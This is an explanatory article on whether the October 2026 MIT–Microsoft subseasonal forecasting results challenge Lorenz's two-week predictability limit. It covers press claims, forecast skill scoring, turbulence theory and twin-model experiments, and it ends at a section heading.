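# The MIT–Microsoft subseasonal forecast results and Lorenz's two-week limit

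## The October 2026 claim and the terms needed to judge it

A subseasonal forecast describes the weather roughly two to six weeks ahead. It covers the period between the ordinary weather forecast, which is now fairly accurate for one or two weeks, and the seasonal outlook, which gives the odds of a warm or wet season. Farmers choosing a planting date and utilities buying fuel for a cold spell would like good subseasonal forecasts but have seldom had them. Edward Lorenz, the MIT meteorologist who founded modern chaos theory, gave one reason in the 1960s. He argued that small errors in the starting state of a forecast grow until they spoil any prediction of day-to-day weather after about two weeks, a horizon known as Lorenz's limit.

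On 14 October 2026, *Nature* published *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for improving forecasts beyond the two-week limit. The method, probabilistic bias correction (PBC), learns the recurring mistakes of an existing forecast model and adjusts the model's probabilities to offset them. Seven of the thirteen authors list Microsoft as an affiliation. Two work at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose models PBC corrects, and one, the climatologist Judah Cohen, is at MIT. MicroDuet, the team's entry in ECMWF's live forecasting competition, was built from two PBC-corrected forecasts and finished first in autumn 2025.

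Some coverage went further and said the result undermined Lorenz's two-week limit. Whether it does depends on what the limit covers and exactly what the team measured.

### What the press wrote and what the paper claims

The boldest wording appeared in *Popular Science*, where the subtitle of Paul (2026), *New weather model may finally offer a reliable six-week forecast*, presents the model as a challenge to half a century of chaos theory. The article's photo caption, which says the model "sidesteps some of the barriers", is milder and much closer to the paper.

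The case against Lorenz rests mostly on remarks by Cohen. MIT's own announcement, *Researchers improve weather forecasts looking two to six weeks out* (Winn, 2026), quotes Cohen describing a theoretical limit past which "the noise in the system grows so much that it overwhelms any signal". Cohen thinks this idea may have discouraged people from exploring longer forecasts, and adds, "I never really believed that completely." Cohen's reason is that the atmosphere, though free in theory to form endless patterns, "likes to fall into these favorite patterns over and over again". One pattern sets off the next, like dominoes, so a forecaster who knows the sequence can predict some of what follows.

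MIT News described an example of such a chain in one of Cohen's winter outlooks. Warm water in the Barents and Kara Seas and easterly winds high above the equator pointed to a weaker polar vortex (the ring of strong winds around the Arctic stratosphere) in early winter. A weak vortex can bring cold to parts of Eurasia and North America.

The paper makes no such case against Lorenz. Guan and colleagues cite his 1969 article when they write that the two-week horizon "marks a transition in predictability". (Both Paul and Winn date Lorenz's work to the 1970s.) Beyond that horizon, they say, small differences in the starting conditions can produce very different weather, and a single forecast cannot express the uncertainty. They come closest to the headlines when they write of surmounting "this predictability barrier", but they credit that to probabilistic forecasting in general, which weather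 centres have practised for decades. They present PBC as a tool that corrects predictable errors in existing models and leaves the atmospheric dynamics to those models. This mechanism is separate from Cohen's dominoes, because PBC could score well by correcting those errors whether or not the idea of favourite patterns is right.

Winn also writes that the team's forecasts "for the first time beat climatologic averages between two and six weeks", which overstates their novelty. In the paper's own tests, ECMWF's dynamical model with its standard correction already beats the long-term averages for temperature and pressure. Two decades earlier, in *Monthly forecasting system*, Vitart (2003) reviewed the first year of ECMWF's monthly forecasts and found some useful skill at days 19–32 over North America, Asia and the southern extratropics, though not over Europe. Guan and colleagues can claim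 consistency, since their corrected forecasts beat the averages for every variable they tested.

Doubts about a fixed two-week limit are not new either. Hoskins (2012), in *Predictability Beyond the Deterministic Limit*, questioned the traditional idea of such a limit and considered whether forecasts could have some skill on every timescale from hours to decades. Hoskins looked for that skill in slowly evolving phenomena and in the way slower conditions change the probability of faster weather events.

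There is little comment from outside the team, and most of it comes from a page of clippings kept by MIT's press office. Ken Mahan, a meteorologist at the *Boston Globe*, wrote on 13 November that the technique "signals a tremendous breakthrough in the accuracy of longer range forecasting", according to an extract in MIT News' *Predicting the weather weeks in advance has always been a challenge*. Marshall Shepherd, an atmospheric scientist, discussed PBC in a *Forbes* column on the weather for the US midterm elections. MIT News' *A First Look At The U.S. Midterm Election Day Weather Forecast* summarizes him as saying that the tool could extend predictability beyond two weeks, which is the closest any of these outsiders comes to the claim about Lorenz. On 2 December Cohen discussed the tool with the Weather Channel's Jim Cantore on the Boston station GBH, according to MIT News' *Is AI Coming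 for the Weather Channel's Jim Cantore*. Lapointe's (2026) *Gizmodo* article, *Forget the 10-Day Forecast*, quotes only Cohen.

These are favorable reviews, mostly from working forecasters and broadcasters, and a press office chose the extracts. They are some evidence that practitioners find the result exciting, but they contain no independent assessment of the chaos theory.

### Why forecasters speak of a desert

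Much of the coverage also used forecasters' name for the subseasonal range, the "predictability desert". CBS Boston said in a segment listed in MIT News' *An accurate 6-week weather forecast* that the team may have broken through it. The team had already used the phrase in the title of a conference abstract, *Bridging the "Predictability Desert"* (Mouatadid, Weyn and colleagues, 2026).

Nobody seems to know who first called the subseasonal range a desert. Guan and colleagues credit a 2012 article by Frédéric Vitart of ECMWF and two co-authors, as does Microsoft on its page about the project. But the World Climate Research Programme's *Subseasonal to Seasonal Prediction Research Implementation Plan*, published in June 2012, already described the range as one that "has long been considered" a desert. The idea goes back at least to the 1980s. In *S2S Forecasting*, Vitart and Brown (2019) point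 to experiments published in 1986, in which extended forecasts did no better than assuming that the weather at the end of the ordinary forecast would continue. They write that those failures reinforced the desert's reputation for a long time.

Vitart and Brown attribute the difficulty of subseasonal forecasting to its timing. After two weeks, the atmosphere's starting conditions have lost much of their influence, and changes in the sea surface, which drive seasonal outlooks, have not yet had time to affect the weather strongly.

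Guan and colleagues put more weight on the models. They attribute the desert to model errors that compound from step to step and to atmosphere, land, ocean and sea ice interacting at different speeds. Microsoft's project page, by contrast, attributes the poor accuracy of dynamical models in this range to chaos. If chaos were the only cause, no correction applied afterwards could make these forecasts accurate. To the extent that faulty models are the cause, a method like PBC can improve the forecasts, but its success would be little evidence about Lorenz's limit.

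Jadwiga Richter and Everette Joseph of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research gave an outside view in *Eos*, an earth-science magazine, in October 2025, a year before the *Nature* paper. They wrote that forecasts three to four weeks ahead may be strikingly good for a region in one season and poor in the next, depending on the state of the ocean, the land surface, the stratosphere and large tropical patterns such as the Madden–Julian oscillation (MJO), a band of storminess that moves east around the globe in about 30 to 60 days. Forecasters call the good spells windows of opportunity. Richter and Joseph say these windows are themselves hard to predict, and they doubt that forecasts in this range will ever be consistently skilful everywhere.

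### Models, ensembles and the baseline

PBC corrects forecasts from two kinds of model. A dynamical model uses the laws of physics to calculate how the observed state of the atmosphere and ocean will change. An AI weather model learns from historical data how weather tends to develop. The leading subseasonal systems of both kinds forecast in many short steps, each building on the last, so a small error in one step can grow large by week three.

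Forecasters also run a model many times, with slight changes to its starting conditions or internal settings, and call the collection of runs an ensemble. ECMWF's subseasonal ensemble has had 101 runs since June 2023. If 30 of them produce an unusually warm week in Texas, the raw forecast probability of that outcome is about 30%.

A percentage like this is useful only if it improves on climatology, the baseline forecast that gives each outcome its long-term frequency for the place and time of year. Guan and colleagues forecast weekly average temperature over land, weekly total precipitation over land and weekly average air pressure at sea level. They divide the possible values of each into quintiles, five ranges that are equally likely in the historical record. To set the boundaries for each point on a global grid, they take observations from the target date and the dates two and four days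 before and after it in each of the past 20 years, then divide these 100 values into five equal groups. Climatology therefore always gives each quintile a 20% chance.

Forecast models make two kinds of error, which need different remedies. The first is systematic error, or bias, which recurs in the same direction. If a model makes week three too cold over Canada nearly every winter, comparing old forecasts with observations will reveal the bias, and the next forecast can allow for it. The second kind can arise when a small disturbance over the Pacific goes unmeasured and the model sends a storm to the wrong coast. A similar gap in the data may shift the next forecast the other way. Past forecasts can show how wide this uncertainty is, but not which direction the error will take. Lorenz's limit concerns this second kind of error, while PBC is aimed mainly at the first.

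Forecast centres have long corrected systematic errors. In the ECMWF system that Vitart described in 2003, the model began to drift noticeably from reality after about ten days. ECMWF measured the drift by running the same model five times for the same calendar date in each of the previous 12 years, then subtracted the typical error. These reruns, called hindcasts, are still the basis of operational debiasing, the standard correction today. Centres judge whether a forecast is unusually warm by comparing it with the model's own hindcasts instead of with observations. PBC should therefore be judged by how much it adds to a correction that forecasters already have.

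### How small scores can matter

The paper's main measure is the ranked probability skill score, or RPSS. It starts from a penalty, the ranked probability score (RPS), for each place and week:

RPS = (F₁ − O₁)² + (F₂ − O₂)² + (F₃ − O₃)² + (F₄ − O₄)² + (F₅ − O₅)²

F₁ is the forecast chance that the week falls in the lowest fifth, F₂ the chance that it falls in the lowest two fifths, and so on up to F₅, which is always 1. Each O is 1 if the week did fall in that range and 0 if it did not. Because the chances accumulate, a forecast that misses by one fifth pays less than one that misses by four. The skill score then compares total penalties:

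RPSS = 1 − (total RPS of the forecast ÷ total RPS of climatology)

The totals cover all places and weeks in the test, with each grid cell weighted by its area. A perfect forecast scores 1, climatology scores 0, and a forecast worse than climatology scores below 0.

A forecast that tilts towards warmth might give the five ranges, from coldest to warmest, probabilities of 15, 15, 20, 20 and 30%. If it is well calibrated, meaning that over many such forecasts the outcomes occur with those frequencies, the penalties are as follows.

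| Actual outcome | How often it occurs | RPS of the forecast | RPS of climatology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 15% | 1.5525 | 1.20 |
| Second fifth | 15% | 0.8525 | 0.60 |
| Middle fifth | 20% | 0.4525 | 0.40 |
| Fourth fifth | 20% | 0.4525 | 0.60 |
| Highest fifth | 30% | 0.8525 | 1.20 |
| Average over many forecasts | | 0.7975 | 0.83 |

The forecast's average error score is 0.0325 lower than climatology's 0.83, which gives an RPSS of about 0.04. That is a small gain on a scale that ends at 1, but the forecast raises the chance of a very warm week from 20% to 30%, making it twice as likely as a very cold one. A power company that plans for heavy demand once the chance passes 25% would act on this forecast but not on climatology, though the very warm week would not occur in seven out of ten such cases.

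A very different set of forecasts can produce the same RPSS of about 0.04. For example, seven forecasts out of eight could repeat climatology while the eighth gives 5, 10, 15, 20 and 50%, with all eight well calibrated. A global average therefore does not show whether skill is spread thinly over every week or concentrated in a few windows of opportunity.

Most scores in the paper are about this size, and the global ones range from below zero to about 0.2. Winn's statement that PBC "doubled forecasting accuracy" should be read with these scores in mind. The doubling in the paper applies to ECMWF's AI model, whose average RPSS was 0.03.

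### Which weeks the paper scores

The figure "six weeks" recurs in the coverage, including Paul's and Lapointe's headlines and CBS News' *MIT researchers use AI to improve weather forecasts*, which continues "up to 6 weeks in advance". It comes from the usual definition of the subseasonal range, which Guan and colleagues also use in their introduction. However, they report scores only for days 19–25, which they call week 3, and days 26–32, which they call week 4. Губайловский correctly wrote of three to four weeks in the Russian article *ИИ научил прогнозы погоды заглядывать на месяц вперед* ("AI has taught weather forecasts to look a month ahead").

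ECMWF used the same two periods in 2002, when its monthly forecasts started on Wednesdays and ran for 32 days, because they lined up with calendar weeks from Sunday to Saturday. Vitart also explained that the forecasts used weekly averages because, so far ahead, the model probably had more skill for a whole week than for any single day. Guan and colleagues also score weekly values. A good result for days 19–25 therefore means that the model can better estimate the odds of a warm or wet week, but doesn't show whether it can predict rain on day 22.

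ECMWF announced on 4 December 2026 that its AI model now issues experimental forecasts up to six weeks ahead (Snell 2026, *AIFS-SUBS*). Nothing in PBC's design seems to prevent its use on these forecasts. But skill generally shrinks as lead time grows, so success at day 32 is weak evidence of success at day 42, and a claim about the sixth week would need its own test.

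## Theory: what Lorenz's two-week limit says

Lorenz's limit comes from work he published in the 1960s. In 1963 he showed that small errors in the starting state can ruin a forecast of the distant future, though he could not say how distant. In 1969 he went further, arguing that the weather may have a forecast horizon that better observations can hardly extend. Paul and Winn's later date may come from his 1972 talk to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, *Predictability*, in which he asked whether a butterfly in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas.

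### Small differences that double

Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, began with systems whose present state completely fixes their future. If such a system has a finite number of variables and stays within bounds, it must sooner or later come back very close to a state it has already passed through. If small differences did not grow, the system would then follow its old path closely and keep repeating itself. So in a system that never repeats itself, two states that look the same must be able to lead to very different later states.

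Lorenz found an example in three equations for a layer of fluid heated from below. The fluid turned one way for a few circuits and then the other, switching at irregular intervals. But the height of each peak in one of the variables almost exactly determined the height of the next. He idealized this relation as a rule for numbers between 0 and 1: double the number if it is below one half, and otherwise double it and subtract the result from 2. Starting from 0.230, the rule gives 0.560 after seven steps. Starting from 0.231, it gives 0.432. The gap doubles at every step, from 0.001 to 0.128.

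The same arithmetic applies to Cohen's picture of weather patterns falling like dominoes. A forecaster may know exactly how one pattern leads to the next and still get the forecast wrong after several steps, if each step magnifies the error in the description of the first pattern.

In 1963, Lorenz concluded that nobody can predict the sufficiently distant future of the atmosphere "by any method" without exact knowledge of the present. This applies to AI models as much as to physical ones. But his paper doesn't put the limit at two weeks, and says only that "conceivably it could be a few days or a few centuries". Lorenz added that if all other methods of finding the limit failed, meteorologists could wait for the atmosphere to produce two nearly identical states and watch what followed.

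If errors double at a fixed rate, the horizon is easy to calculate:

T = D × log₂(L ÷ E)

Here D is the doubling time, E is the starting error and L is the error at which the forecast becomes useless. In his 1972 talk, Lorenz put the doubling time at about three days for the larger features of the weather. Suppose a temperature forecast becomes useless once its error reaches 8 °C. A starting error of 1 °C then gives nine useful days, 0.5 °C gives twelve and 0.25 °C gives fifteen. Each halving of the starting error adds three days. This is a rough guide, since errors grow more slowly once they are large. A 30-day forecast would need a starting error below 0.01 °C, which is unachievable in practice, but the formula sets no final limit.

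### Errors that climb from small eddies to large

The three-day doubling time applies to features large enough for the ordinary network of weather stations to pick up. Errors in the positions of individual clouds double within hours. Nobody tries to forecast single clouds weeks ahead, but Lorenz argued that errors in small features go on to cause errors in larger ones.

Lorenz (1975) roughly estimated in *Climatic Predictability* that small-scale errors reach their full size within a fraction of a day. After a day or so, they have produced errors of about 1 °C and 1 metre per second in the large-scale pattern, which then double every three days, just as initial errors of that size would. By these estimates, halving the error in the small features extends the forecast by hours at most.

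The calculation behind this is in Lorenz's 1969 *Tellus* article, "The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion". He divided the atmosphere's motion into 21 bands, each with waves half as long as those in the band before, from 40,000 km down to 38 m. He put a small error into the shortest waves and calculated how long it would take for a forecast of each band to become no better than a random guess. It took about an hour for cumulus clouds and a few days for ordinary weather systems. *Revisiting Lorenz's and Lilly's Empirical Formulas for Predictability Estimates* (Shen, Pielke and Zeng, 2024) reproduces figures from his table, which range from 2.9 minutes for the shortest waves to 16.8 days for the longest.

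Lorenz noticed a regularity in these times. The extra time that the error needed to take over each successive band shrank by a factor of roughly 0.63 for every halving of the wavelength. In the early 1970s the meteorologist Douglas Lilly connected this factor with the theory of turbulence. An error spreads from one size of eddy to the next in about the time the eddy takes to turn over, which is its size divided by its speed. The speed depends on the energy spectrum, the way the energy of motion divides among eddies of different sizes. If the energy falls off as k⁻ⁿ, where k is the wavenumber (large for small eddies) and n is the slope of the spectrum, the turnover time τ follows a formula that appears in *Chaotic measures as an alternative to spectral measures for analysing turbulent flow* (2024):

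τ(k) ∝ k^((n − 3)/2)

Lorenz used a slope of 5/3, which is typical of three-dimensional turbulence. With that slope, an eddy half the size moves at 79% of the speed, so it turns over in 0.5 ÷ 0.79 = 0.63 of the time. If the largest eddies take one unit of time, an error that starts in infinitely small eddies needs

1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + 0.63³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7 units

to reach the top. The series has infinitely many terms but a finite total.

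If the slope is 3 instead, an eddy half the size moves at half the speed, so it takes just as long to turn over as the larger one, and every term in the series equals 1. The table compares the two totals as observations extend to smaller and smaller eddies.

| Shortest wavelength in the sum | Number of bands | Total time, slope 5/3 | Total time, slope 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 km | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
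| 2,500 km | 5 | 2.43 | 5 |
| 78 km | 10 | 2.68 | 10 |
| 38 m | 21 | 2.70 | 21 |
| Infinitely short | No end | 2.70 | No limit |

With a slope of 3, better observations always extend the forecast, because each halving of the smallest observed eddy adds the same amount of forecast time. With a steeper spectrum, small eddies turn over more slowly than large ones, so each halving adds more time than the last. *Upscale and downscale error growth* (ECMWF, 2017) gives a finite limit only for slopes below 3.

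With a slope of 5/3, measuring ever smaller eddies soon adds little to the forecast horizon. The last step in Lorenz's table, up to the longest waves, took 6.7 days. Multiplying that by 2.7 gives a horizon of 18.1 days, close to the 16.8 he calculated directly. Using the same series, Shen and colleagues find that eddies smaller than 38 m contribute less than two minutes to the total, so even perfect measurements of them would barely extend the horizon.

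*Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) proposes that, even without this particular series, the horizon is finite if the growth rate rises fast enough as the error shrinks. Each halving of the error then adds less forecast time than the last, whereas in the simple doubling argument it always adds the same amount.

### What the sum leaves in dispute

The real atmosphere has both slopes. Energy falls off with a slope near 3 across the largest weather systems and near 5/3 in the mesoscale, which covers systems up to a few hundred kilometres across. The finite limit therefore depends on the smaller systems. Leung studied this mixed spectrum with simplified turbulence models and found that its steep part substantially dampens the fast error growth expected from the shallow part. The fast growth may appear only in global forecast models that resolve scales of a few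 kilometres, so coarser models may miss part of what Lorenz described.

Lorenz's model combines an equation for two-dimensional flow with a spectrum of slope 5/3, which *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* describes as the main objection to it. The number of dimensions matters because simplified theories of turbulence imply an intrinsic limit in three dimensions but not in two, as Snyder (2004) reported in *On the predictability of flows with many scales*. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) finds that in two-dimensional flow, the interaction of many eddies can even make the large-scale motion more predictable. Large weather systems are so wide and shallow that they behave almost like two-dimensional flow, but thunderstorms do not. Neither the two-dimensional nor the three-dimensional calculations settle what happens when large weather systems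 and thunderstorms are coupled.

Shen and colleagues dispute the factor of 0.63. It equals 2 to the power −2/3, but when they recalculated the exponent from successive rows of Lorenz's table, they got values from 0.50 to 2.17 instead of a steady 0.67. They also note that Lilly's turnover time and the time an error takes to fill a band are different physical quantities. But they accept that any constant factor below 1 still gives a finite total. Their fits to the table give average exponents of 0.74 and 0.82, depending on whether they leave out one extreme value. Putting these into the series gives horizons of about 16.6 and 15.5 days. Their criticism therefore weakens the explanation from turbulence theory but changes Lorenz's estimate little.

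Another of their objections seems less persuasive. They note that the total becomes infinite if one adds a turnover time for every wavenumber instead of every doubling in size. On a globe 40,000 km around, there are about 20,000 wavenumbers between wavelengths of 1 and 2 km. In Lorenz's picture, an error grows from 1 km to 2 km in a single step, so adding 20,000 turnover times would count much the same growth again and again.

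Shen and colleagues list several points on which they and a reviewer agree. One is that Lorenz's 1969 model does not represent the real atmosphere, and another is that the model's faults do not show that the real atmosphere is predictable for longer. They also agree that many global simulations detailed enough to represent clouds have supported the two-week limit, especially in the middle latitudes, though the limit could be longer in the tropics.

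The smallest eddies may matter less to today's forecasts than this suggests. Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined ensemble simulations of two winter storms and found that the starting errors were greatest at the longest wavelengths. The large-scale flow carries so much energy that a tiny percentage error in it can harm a forecast as much as knowing almost nothing about the small eddies. Durran and Gingrich suggest that such errors often limit forecasts before a cascade from the smallest scales does. Their argument applies to current forecasts, and the cascade would remain even without the large-scale errors.

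*Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect* presents the finite horizon as a scaling argument that, at the time, nobody had proved for the full equations of fluid flow. The paper says anyone who could prove or disprove the argument should apply for one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prizes.

### Where the two weeks came from

Early estimates of the limit varied by a factor of two. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* lists 7 days from Thompson in 1957, 10 days from Robinson in 1967 and about 14 days from Lorenz in 1969. The two-week figure is older than Lorenz's 1969 table, however.

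Most estimates came from what Lorenz (1982) called common practice. A researcher runs a model from two slightly different starting states, treats one run as the real weather and the other as the forecast, and measures how quickly they diverge. In 1966 a US National Academy of Sciences panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney reported results from several such experiments. In a global model built by Yale Mintz and Akio Arakawa, errors doubled in about five days. According to Shen and colleagues in *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit*, the panel extrapolated its figure of about two weeks from this doubling time. The panel thought the limit would be somewhat longer in summer than in winter.

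At that rate, an error doubles 2.8 times in fourteen days, growing sevenfold. At the three-day doubling time that Lorenz gave in 1972, the same growth takes only about eight days. The simple doubling argument also implies that better observations always extend the forecast horizon. The original two weeks therefore depended on the models and observing plans of the 1960s, unlike the fixed horizon of the 1969 article, which was similar in length.

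Shen and colleagues think this similarity is one reason why people later credited the figure to Lorenz. His result of 16.8 days for the longest waves and Lilly's formula both looked like confirmation. Lorenz seems to have distinguished the two-week limit from his own result. His 1993 book, *The Essence of Chaos*, traces the limit to Charney's report and doesn't discuss any of his five papers from 1969.

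Other calculations suggested a longer limit. In UCAR's *Early history of global atmospheric and climate modeling at NCAR*, a modeller at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research recalls a similar experiment from the 1960s. The error seemed to peak at about three weeks, and the results went to Charney. Lorenz also got about three weeks in the 1970s and 1980s, using his 1969 model with a gap in the energy spectrum. In 1975 he wrote only of "an absolute limit of a few weeks".

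Shen and colleagues now want to call the two-week figure a "Predictability Limit Hypothesis", by analogy with Moore's Law, the rule of thumb about progress in computer chips. This seems a fair description of the number, though it understates the reasoning for some kind of limit. Because the number is imprecise, it also matters which limit is used to interpret the October 2026 results. Guan and colleagues score two periods. Days 19–25 lie beyond a two-week limit but straddle a three-week one, while days 26–32 lie beyond both.

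### What the limit does not cover

In his 1972 talk, Lorenz proposed that over the years, tiny disturbances can change the order in which tornadoes occur but not how often they occur. Small errors can therefore ruin a forecast that a storm will arrive on day 22 without changing the long-term odds of a storm. Climatology consists of such odds, and a forecaster can improve on them even at long range if something known today still makes a particular week different from an average one.

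In the same talk, Lorenz said that weekly average temperatures and weekly total rainfall might be predictable further ahead than entire weather patterns. These are two of the three quantities in the PBC paper, so he had allowed for this kind of result more than 50 years before it appeared. A scheme would prove him wrong, he said, if it generally gave good day-to-day forecasts at two weeks or more. PBC makes no day-to-day forecasts at that range, so it could not prove him wrong even if its forecasts were perfect.

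The limit also assumes a model without faults. Lorenz described his paired runs as a simulation of "perfect forecasting technique but imperfect observations". In real forecasts, both are imperfect. In 1972 he attributed forecast errors mainly to gaps in observations of larger features, incomplete knowledge of the physics and approximations in the models. PBC corrects some of the errors caused by the last two.

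In 1975, Lorenz took up the role of slower influences and distinguished two kinds of climatic prediction. The first is a forecast of how conditions will change over time, such as whether next winter will be colder than normal. The second is an estimate of how the climate would differ under other conditions, such as twice as much carbon dioxide in the air, without specifying when any particular state will occur. He was thinking mostly of years and centuries, but he noted that the same procedures apply to shorter fluctuations.

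A subseasonal forecast is of the first kind, since it concerns a particular week, but it can also use predictability of the second kind. Suppose a stretch of ocean is unusually warm, and warm water there tends to bring wet weeks to a nearby coast. If the water will probably stay warm for a month, the forecaster can replace the climatology of all years with the climatology of warm-water years. As Lorenz explained, this should give some skill at any range at which the sea temperature is predictable, particularly for averages over time. The growth of small errors in the atmosphere does not remove this skill, because it does not depend on knowing the atmosphere's starting state.

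Jagadish Shukla made a bolder case in a 1998 *Science* article, "Predictability in the Midst of Chaos". Shukla argued that in parts of the tropics, sea surface temperature controls winds and rainfall so strongly that the atmosphere's starting state hardly matters. Forecasters could therefore predict the broad pattern of rainfall there for as long as they could predict the ocean. Shukla expected this to work outside the tropics only in some regions, and only when changes in the tropical Pacific were large, as in a strong El Niño.

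Lorenz also considered a source of long-range forecast skill that does not depend on slow changes in the ocean. A system he called "almost intransitive" may keep one set of typical conditions for a long time and then switch to another through its internal workings alone. This is probably the closest he came in 1975 to Cohen's idea of favourite patterns, though his main example was the alternation between ice ages and warmer periods. He thought it would be hard to establish whether the effect was important, partly because observers could easily mistake it for the influence of sea temperature.

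Even a slow influence that forecasters understand perfectly may be weak compared with ordinary weather. Suppose that at some location a slow signal moves the temperature up or down by about 1 °C, while unpredictable daily weather adds variations of about 4 °C (both are standard deviations). A forecaster who knows the signal exactly and nothing about the daily weather can achieve a correlation with the actual temperature of at most

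r = 1 ÷ √(1² + 4²) ≈ 0.24

A correlation of 1 would be perfect and 0 would be useless. Averaging over a week helps, because some of the noise cancels out. It does not cancel as fast as seven separate days would suggest, since one warm day tends to follow another. If the week contains the equivalent of two independent samples of noise, the variance of the noise falls by half, from 16 to 8, while the signal stays the same:

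r = 1 ÷ √(1 + 8) ≈ 0.33

The forecaster knows no more about any single day than before. The improvement comes entirely from asking about the week as a whole.

A correlation of 0.33 means that the signal accounts for only one ninth of the variation between weeks, but it can still shift the odds by a useful amount. If the variations follow a normal distribution, a signal of +1 °C raises the chance of a week in the warmest fifth from 20% to about 30% and lowers the chance of one in the coldest fifth from 20% to about 11%. A signal of +2 °C raises the chance of a week in the warmest fifth to about 43%. Most weeks have weaker signals than that, so the occasional strong one is a window of opportunity for a more useful forecast.

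Across all weeks combined, this ideal forecast would have an RPSS of only about 0.06. The temperatures are invented, so 0.06 doesn't estimate the highest score real forecasts could reach. But a score of that size could come from a poor forecast in a place with a strong signal, or from the best possible forecast in a place with a weak one. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know how much of the weather in weeks three and four is predictable.

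## Simulation: how far ahead a near-perfect forecast could see

Researchers made most early estimates of the predictability limit by rerunning a weather model with one small detail changed, which they cannot do with the real weather.

### Running a model against itself

Meteorologists call such a pair of runs, started from almost identical states, a twin experiment. The two weather maps match at first, but their differences grow until they level off, or saturate. By then the maps look no more alike than two plausible maps picked at random, so knowing one run no longer helps to predict the other.

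Both runs use the same model, so they share its faults. If the model makes Canada too cold, it does so in both runs, and the fault cancels out when they are compared. A twin experiment therefore measures the error that concerned Lorenz, which grows from a small difference at the start, and leaves out the model faults that PBC corrects. It still depends on the model to make differences grow as fast as they would in the real atmosphere.

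In 2019, Zhang, Sun and colleagues, in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, described this growth with an equation adapted from one that Lorenz proposed in 1982:

dε/dt = (αε + β)(1 − ε)

Here ε is the difference between the runs, measured by wind energy and expressed as a fraction of its saturated value. Existing differences grow at rate α in large weather systems, while small processes such as thunderstorms add new ones at rate β, even when ε is almost zero. The last factor slows the growth as the difference approaches saturation.

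Whether a final limit exists depends on β. The table shows how long ε takes to reach 95% when α is 0.6 per day and β is either 0.001 per day or zero, all invented rates. Today's starting error corresponds to an ε of 1%. Because ε measures energy, cutting the error to a tenth cuts ε to a hundredth.

| Starting error | Horizon with β = 0.001 | Horizon with β = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 12.3 days | 12.6 days |
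| One tenth of today's | 15.4 days | 20.3 days |
| One hundredth of today's | 15.5 days | 27.9 days |
| Approaching zero | 15.5 days | No limit |

Without β, every tenfold improvement in the starting state extends the forecast range by 7.7 days, but with β, the first adds about three days and the next only about two hours.

### What physics-based models show

Zhang and colleagues, who included scientists from ECMWF and MIT's Lorenz Center, used ECMWF's operational model with grid points about 9 km apart. They ran ten-member ensembles for 20 days from six dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016. One set of ensembles started with realistic errors and the other with errors a tenth as large. In the midlatitudes, the differences between ensemble members stopped growing after 10–12 days in the first set and 14–15 days in the second.

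In one case, a model run started on 24 December 2015 failed to predict a cold spell in northern Europe 15 days later. A second run, whose starting state differed by only a tenth of the usual uncertainty, predicted slightly warmer weather than normal in northern Europe and extreme cold in most of the United States, where the weather was actually near normal.

The limit was shorter for smaller features: under three days for features below 200 km, under five days below 400 km and under ten days below 1,000 km. The differences spread roughly as Lorenz had described. They first appeared where it was raining in a storm developing over the US west coast, and within three days had spread throughout the midlatitudes.

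Fuqing Zhang and colleagues thought day-to-day weather forecasts were useful to about ten days and that better starting data could add up to five more. Cutting the starting error by 20% might gain one day, and halving it might gain two. After a tenfold cut, they expected further improvements to add only hours or even minutes. In Penn State's *Predictability limit*, Zhang said they believed they had found the limit of weather prediction.

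That is a confident statement for experiments covering two short periods. The team also ran a US model with a 3-km grid, fine enough to represent thunderstorms more directly, and found similar error growth. But they could run only ten-day simulations, too short to show saturation at two weeks.

Žagar and Szunyogh questioned the method. Sun (2020), in *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"*, answered that their concern about model error does not apply to the intrinsic limit, which remains even with a nearly perfect model and starting state. This is right for model errors that cancel between the twin simulations, but an error that changes how fast the twins diverge would still change the estimated limit. The original paper acknowledges that better models might change the estimate, and suggests that they would probably shorten it by resolving more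 small-scale instability.

Falko Judt of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research had already run a global twin experiment with a storm-resolving model, described in *Insights into Atmospheric Predictability through Global Convection-Permitting Model Simulations* (2018). The experiment deliberately left out model error and realistic starting errors. Differences between the runs at first grew as they would in turbulence with a slope of 5/3, then from day 2 to day 13 grew much as in the slope-3 case, in which theory sets no final limit. The simulation therefore showed both kinds of growth, which theorists had struggled to combine, and Judt concluded that the limit was finite, at about two to three weeks for the globe as a whole.

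The global figure combines regions with different limits. In a follow-up study, *Atmospheric Predictability of the Tropics, Middle Latitudes, and Polar Regions*, Judt (2020) found a limit of more than 20 days in the tropics and shorter limits elsewhere. Current tropical forecasts make little use of this potential. *Scales of predictability at different latitudes* describes a lack of short-term predictability in the tropics and recommends methods that use longer-term statistical predictability instead. Days 19–25 in the PBC results therefore lie beyond Judt's estimated limit for the midlatitudes but may fall partly within the estimated limit for the tropics.

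A more direct test for a final limit is to keep shrinking the starting error and see whether the forecast horizon stops lengthening. Selz, Riemer and Craig (*The transition from practical to intrinsic predictability of midlatitude weather*, 2022) did this for 12 cases between October 2016 and September 2017. They reduced the starting error in steps from 100% of its current size to 0.1% and ran a global model for 31 days each time. The model's 40-km grid was too coarse to resolve thunderstorms, so they added a scheme that represents the storms' effects partly at random.

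Perfecting the starting state extended the forecast horizon by four to five days, much as in Zhang's experiments. Most of the gain came from cutting the starting error to about a tenth of today's. Errors in large weather systems limit the forecast until that point, after which the heat released in clouds creates new errors so fast that further cuts hardly help. When Selz and colleagues replaced the random scheme with a conventional one, the horizon became 5–10% longer, but only for small starting errors. The exact limit therefore depends somewhat on how a model treats clouds.

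The results of these experiments agree with Durran and Gingrich's view that large-scale errors limit today's forecasts more than very small-scale ones do. But even the full gain of four or five days would not extend midlatitude forecasts to day 19, when PBC's first scoring period begins.

### AI models without a butterfly effect

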